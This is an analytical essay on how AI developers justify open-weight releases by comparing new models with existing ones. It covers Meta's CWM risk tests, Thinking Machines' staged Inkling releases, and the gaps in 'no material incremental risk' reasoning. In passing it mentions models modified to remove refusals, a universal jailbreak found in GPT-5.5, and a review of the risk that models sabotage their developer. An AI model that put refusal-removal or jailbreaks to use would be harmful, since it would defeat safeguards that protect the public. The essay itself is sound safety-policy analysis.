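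Thinking Machines wrote that neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small was among the most capable models, so its decision to release them depended mainly on whether publishing them would add "material incremental risk" beyond existing open-weight models. In the company's tests, versions of the models without refusals gave no new uplift, and it added that defenders were already contending with models at least as strong. It did not define "material" or give a score that would have stopped the release.

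Meta gave much more detail in its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers CWM, an open-weight model that writes and reasons about code. Meta compared CWM with its own Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder-480B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. In the hacking tests, each model had ten attempts at each task and passed if at least one succeeded. Some of the results are below.

| Test | CWM | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder | gpt-oss-120b |
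|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 63.6% | 70.5% | 69.0% | 61.4% |
| Professional hacking puzzles, out of 40 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
| Practice machines fully compromised, out of 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 17.7% | 15.9% | 12.5% | 25.0% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 23.8% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 40.7% |

CWM beat at least one of the other models on three of these tests but never had the sole top score. Meta's conclusion that CWM performs "at or below" the level of its peers is therefore true only when CWM is compared with the strongest peer on each test. That comparison is reasonable, since an attacker can use a different model for each task. But the peers were capable, since all four models did about as well as human experts or better on the virology test, where the experts scored 22%.

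Meta placed CWM within the "moderate" risk level of its Frontier AI Framework, which describes outcomes Meta wants to prevent, such as an automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network, or biological weapons coming within reach of people with little skill. Meta argued that CWM was unlikely to bring these outcomes closer, mainly by comparing it with existing models. The tests on the practice machines give some evidence, independent of this comparison, that CWM couldn't carry out a full break-in by itself, at least with the simple tools Meta gave it.

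The first step in Meta's case is the weakest. Meta did not fine-tune CWM to comply with harmful requests, because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. But a malicious user without that expertise can download one of the thousands of models that someone more skilled has already modified to remove refusals. Meta noticed that models sometimes described how to attack a system instead of attacking it, possibly because of their safety training, so the hacking scores may be too low for CWM, its competitors or both. The models refused very few of the biology questions, which makes those scores easier to interpret.

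### The case for publishing

The best argument for releasing a model of ordinary ability is that withholding it may prevent no harm, because people can still download other models. If Thinking Machines had not released Inkling, people could still have downloaded models from DeepSeek and Moonshot. A company that withholds such a model also gives up whatever good the model would have done.

Thinking Machines argues that open weights keep expertise from concentrating in a few laboratories and let people inspect and revise the choices made in building a model. Open weights also help defenders. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix software flaws, and OpenAI turned gpt-oss into classifiers that apply written safety policies. Researchers benefit too, since much of what they know about refusals comes from work that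 needed access to the weights.

But the comparison with existing models reduces the added benefits of a release as well as the added risks. If Inkling adds little danger because similar models already exist, defenders and researchers could have used those models too, so any added benefit has to come from something they lack. Inkling 2 Small had one plausible advantage for organisations that can't or won't use Chinese models. According to Artificial Analysis, publishing its weights would make it the highest-scoring open-weight model from outside China.

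### How small steps add up

The main objection is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next one. Suppose, for example, that the best downloadable model scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and that every developer treats a lead of up to 3 points as immaterial. Ten developers then publish models in turn, each scoring 3 points higher than the one before, and each release raises the chance of a serious attack in any given year by 0.1 percentage points.

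| Release | Best score before | Best score after | Yearly chance of an attack, before and after | Increase relative to existing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 43 | 0.2% to 0.3% | 50% |
| Fourth | 49 | 52 | 0.5% to 0.6% | 20% |
| Seventh | 58 | 61 | 0.8% to 0.9% | 12.5% |
| Tenth | 67 | 70 | 1.1% to 1.2% | 9% |

Each developer can truthfully report that its model is only slightly better than what was already available, even though together the developers have raised the best score by 30 points and made an attack six times as likely. The problem is worse when a developer measures its contribution relative to existing risk, as in the last column, because that figure shrinks as the total risk grows.

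The best score can rise even if every new model is found "comparable" to the best existing one, because tests can't detect small leads. Some developers also release models without making any such comparison. One of them can raise the baseline a long way in a single release, and more careful companies can then compare their own models with that one.

Releases can also help other developers build stronger models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. An assessment of K2.5 that considered only what attackers could do with it would have missed its contribution to Inkling. (Developers also train on the outputs of closed models, so withholding weights wouldn't stop this entirely.)

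One reply is that a single company can't stop the climb, but that depends on what the other developers would do. If the fourth developer in the example withheld its model, and later developers still allowed themselves only a 3-point lead over what was public, the fifth would publish a model scoring 52 instead of 55, and each later release would also score 3 points lower. But if the fifth developer would publish whatever it had built, the fourth would only cause a short delay. I think the second case is closer to how companies behave, though the use of K2.5's output suggests that releases aren't fully independent.

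Another reply is that defences improve too. Thinking Machines thinks that a model too risky to publish today may become less risky as the world around it prepares. Suppose the ten releases took two and a half years and better defences halved the risk each year. The yearly chance of an attack would then end at about 0.21%, almost where it began:

1.2% × 0.5^2.5 ≈ 0.21%

A rising baseline doesn't necessarily mean rising risk if defences also improve, but it is hard to know how fast they are improving. Companies can patch software in days, although many don't, while preparing for a new pathogen takes much longer. Thinking Machines lists how to measure this readiness as a question it has yet to answer.

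Developers could also add a fixed limit to the comparison. In the example, a limit of 60 would allow the first six releases and stop the seventh, even though the seventh adds only 3 points. Comparing each new model with those available on a fixed date would have a similar effect. OpenAI's "High" level served as roughly this kind of limit for gpt-oss. I think a fixed limit is the most convincing answer to the objection, but a company that respects it has to stop publishing while others may carry on.

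### Ease of use

Two models can get the same score on a dangerous task and still differ in how many people can use them for it. CWM has 32 billion parameters and Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion, 15 times as many. A small model that matches a large one makes the same ability available on much cheaper hardware.

Inkling 2 Mini, one of the newest small models, runs on a laptop. Thinking Machines reports that it completed 48.2% of the tasks in DeepSWE v1.1, a coding test. The much larger Kimi K3 completed 68.5%, according to figures that Thinking Machines published with Inkling 2 Small, so the laptop model achieved about 70% of the larger model's score. That ratio may not hold for hacking, which differs from ordinary coding, and it could be very different for biology, where the amount a model remembers matters more. But if a developer compared a laptop model only with Kimi K3, almost any result would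 look reassuring.

Thinking Machines Lab considered whether Inkling's accessibility, capacity for customisation, or ability to handle several kinds of input could make harm easier. It concluded that Inkling didn't meaningfully broaden access to dangerous capabilities because people could already download models that were as strong or stronger. This doesn't fully answer the question, since an equally strong model can be harder to use. According to its model card, Inkling accepts images and audio as well as text, so someone could show it a photograph of a failed experiment instead of describing it. The company's multimodal test covered 17 languages and paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar. Such a test helps show whether the model responds appropriately, but it doesn't measure how much a photograph would help an attacker.

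### Uncertain scores and the choice of comparison

A test that finds no difference between two models may simply be too small to find one. CWM solved 10 of the 40 hacking puzzles and gpt-oss solved 11. If the puzzles are roughly independent and both models have a 25% chance of solving each, the standard error of the difference between their scores is:

√(2 × 0.25 × 0.75 ÷ 40) ≈ 0.097

Two equally good models could therefore score about 19 points apart by chance. The test could also easily fail to detect that one model is considerably better than the other.

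The virology result is much firmer. CWM scored 23.8% (±6.2 points) and gpt-oss scored 40.7% (±8.3). The gap is 16.9 points, with a margin of error of about 10.4, so CWM is very probably at least 6 points worse. Meta drew much the same conclusion about biological risk and hacking risk, but it had better evidence that CWM wouldn't add to biological risk.

A developer could deal with this by deciding before testing how large a lead over existing models it would accept, and releasing the model only if the results rule out a larger one. Small tests currently count in favour of release, but under this rule they would count against it, because they leave more room for an undetected lead. Neither Thinking Machines nor Meta based its argument on such a limit.

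The result also depends on which models a developer chooses for comparison. Meta's three comparison models all date from 2025, while the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* is dated May 11, 2026. The comparison was current when Meta put CWM's weights online in September 2025, but it would have been far out of date as a description of what people could download in May 2026. Old comparison models make a new one look more dangerous than it is, so this error is at least on the cautious side.

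Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one can understate how much releasing the open-weight model would help attackers. To misuse a closed model, an attacker has to get past its safeguards, and the developer can ban the account. An open-weight model that only matches what the closed one can do without safeguards may therefore still give attackers much more than they had. For gpt-oss, the open-weight models in OpenAI's comparison are a better guide than o3 to what attackers already had.

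An outsider can check these choices only if the developer names the models it used for comparison. Meta named them, so anyone can add a newer model and see whether the conclusion holds. Thinking Machines referred only to "existing open-weight models". If it compared Inkling with whichever of them was strongest on each subject, Inkling could have been no better than the best and still more dangerous than almost all the others.

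### The staged release of Inkling 2 Small

These uncertainties matter more because a company that finds a serious problem after releasing weights cannot recall them, whereas delaying release by a month loses only a month of benefits. Comparative claims do have one advantage over absolute ones. A better method of drawing out dangerous abilities could disprove a claim that a model is harmless, but it would probably raise the scores of existing models too, so the comparison could still hold.

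Thinking Machines proposes to reduce the risk of a permanent mistake by widening access in stages. A release can start with access for a limited group through the company's own service, continue with monitored access for the public, and eventually reach open weights. An intermediate stage can be hosted fine-tuning, which gives users more opportunity for misuse than ordinary hosted access but leaves the company in control of the weights. The company says that access should widen only when the evidence supports it, and that a release need not end in open weights.

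Thinking Machines Lab had already done something similar with Inkling-Small. Willison noted on July 16 that the company was still testing the model and would release the weights "once that work is complete". The model card gives the release date as July 30.

On November 5, 2026, Thinking Machines opened Inkling 2 Small to users of its Tinker service. They could fine-tune the model but couldn't download it or their own altered versions. The company planned to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete, but Artificial Analysis listed the date as unconfirmed.

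The evidence that outsiders published at the start of that period covered general ability and cost instead. On launch day, Artificial Analysis reported large gains in general ability. The model improved on office tasks and scored 56% on a test of research-level physics, up from 34% for Inkling-Small. It matched Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on the general index at about 15% of the cost per task.

A day later, *Inkling 2 Small* (2026), by the model-testing company Vals AI, reported on a search for swearing in the model's written reasoning across 2,655 runs on 13 benchmarks. One swear word appeared in 50 of the runs, usually late in a long attempt that went on to fail. Two runaway attempts accounted for 241 of its 316 appearances. The study shows how quickly outsiders can learn about a hosted model's behaviour, but it does not cover whether the model would help with a weapon or how easily someone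 could train away its refusals.

No outside tester seems to have published findings on Inkling 2 Small's dangerous capabilities before the planned release of the weights. Readers had good evidence that the model was much stronger than its predecessor overall, but little evidence about whether its dangerous capabilities were also much stronger. This mattered more than it had in July, because the new model came second in four of six coding comparisons with recent competitors, which weakened the earlier argument that the Inkling models were not especially capable. Thinking Machines had warned that its approach would need to change as its models neared the frontier.

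A week is long enough for testers to find a glaring weakness, but probably too short for defenders to learn much from the model and fix their systems, or for patterns of misuse to appear. Thinking Machines reasonably answers part of this concern by arguing that AI improves so quickly that slow release stages would teach defenders about outdated models.

I am more concerned that, before the testing was finished, the company announced when it intended to publish the weights. The testers could presumably have changed its mind, but it had not said what result would. It had promised a more detailed framework, with criteria for access and conditions for stopping. Without those conditions, an outsider can't tell whether the testing could have prevented the release or only delayed it briefly.

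### Why closed models need a different argument

A developer can release a closed model that is more dangerous than any model people can download, provided its safeguards work. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would have failed any test that required it to be no more dangerous than existing open-weight models. According to Thinking Machines, Anthropic reported in April 2026 that the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic first gave it to a small group of trusted organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could prepare their defences.

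Such a decision relies on filters, monitoring and checks on who has an account, and on the developer's power to tighten them or withdraw access. The developer can therefore correct a judgement that was somewhat wrong, but can't undo harm that has already happened.

A developer that relies on safeguards to justify releasing a closed model has to show that they hold up. The universal jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found in GPT-5.5 was a serious problem for OpenAI's argument. A similar discovery about Inkling would hardly affect the argument for releasing it, which already assumed that people could remove the refusals. A closed model's safeguards also depend on nobody stealing the weights.

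Rising baselines can also affect closed models. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including a public acknowledgment of the change. Even with these conditions, one company's release could give another a reason to lower its own requirements.

### How outside bodies judge these decisions

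The best-known ratings cover companies as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies from A to F. The December 2025 edition graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

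Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ overall, and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.

The three highest grades went to companies that keep their most capable models closed, while four of the other five were known for open-weight models. The companies also differ in how much they publish and how many safety staff they employ, so the grades aren't good evidence about open weights. An overall grade also can't settle whether a particular release was justified, because a company with any grade could publish a harmless model or misjudge a dangerous one. Thinking Machines was not among the eight companies, so the index provides no information about Inkling.

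Reviews of individual risk reports come closer to judging a decision. In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its models would sabotage the company's work or otherwise act against its interests. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall estimate that the risk was very low but questioned some of the reasoning and evidence. Readers could see both Anthropic's argument and METR's assessment of it.

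That review concerned a closed model and a risk that has little to do with refusals, but its format would suit an open-weight release. The developer would publish its comparison models, its own model's scores without refusals, and the largest lead over those models it was willing to accept. A reviewer would then say whether the developer's conclusion followed from that evidence. METR's review of the gpt-oss study was a partial precedent, though it did not address the release decision.
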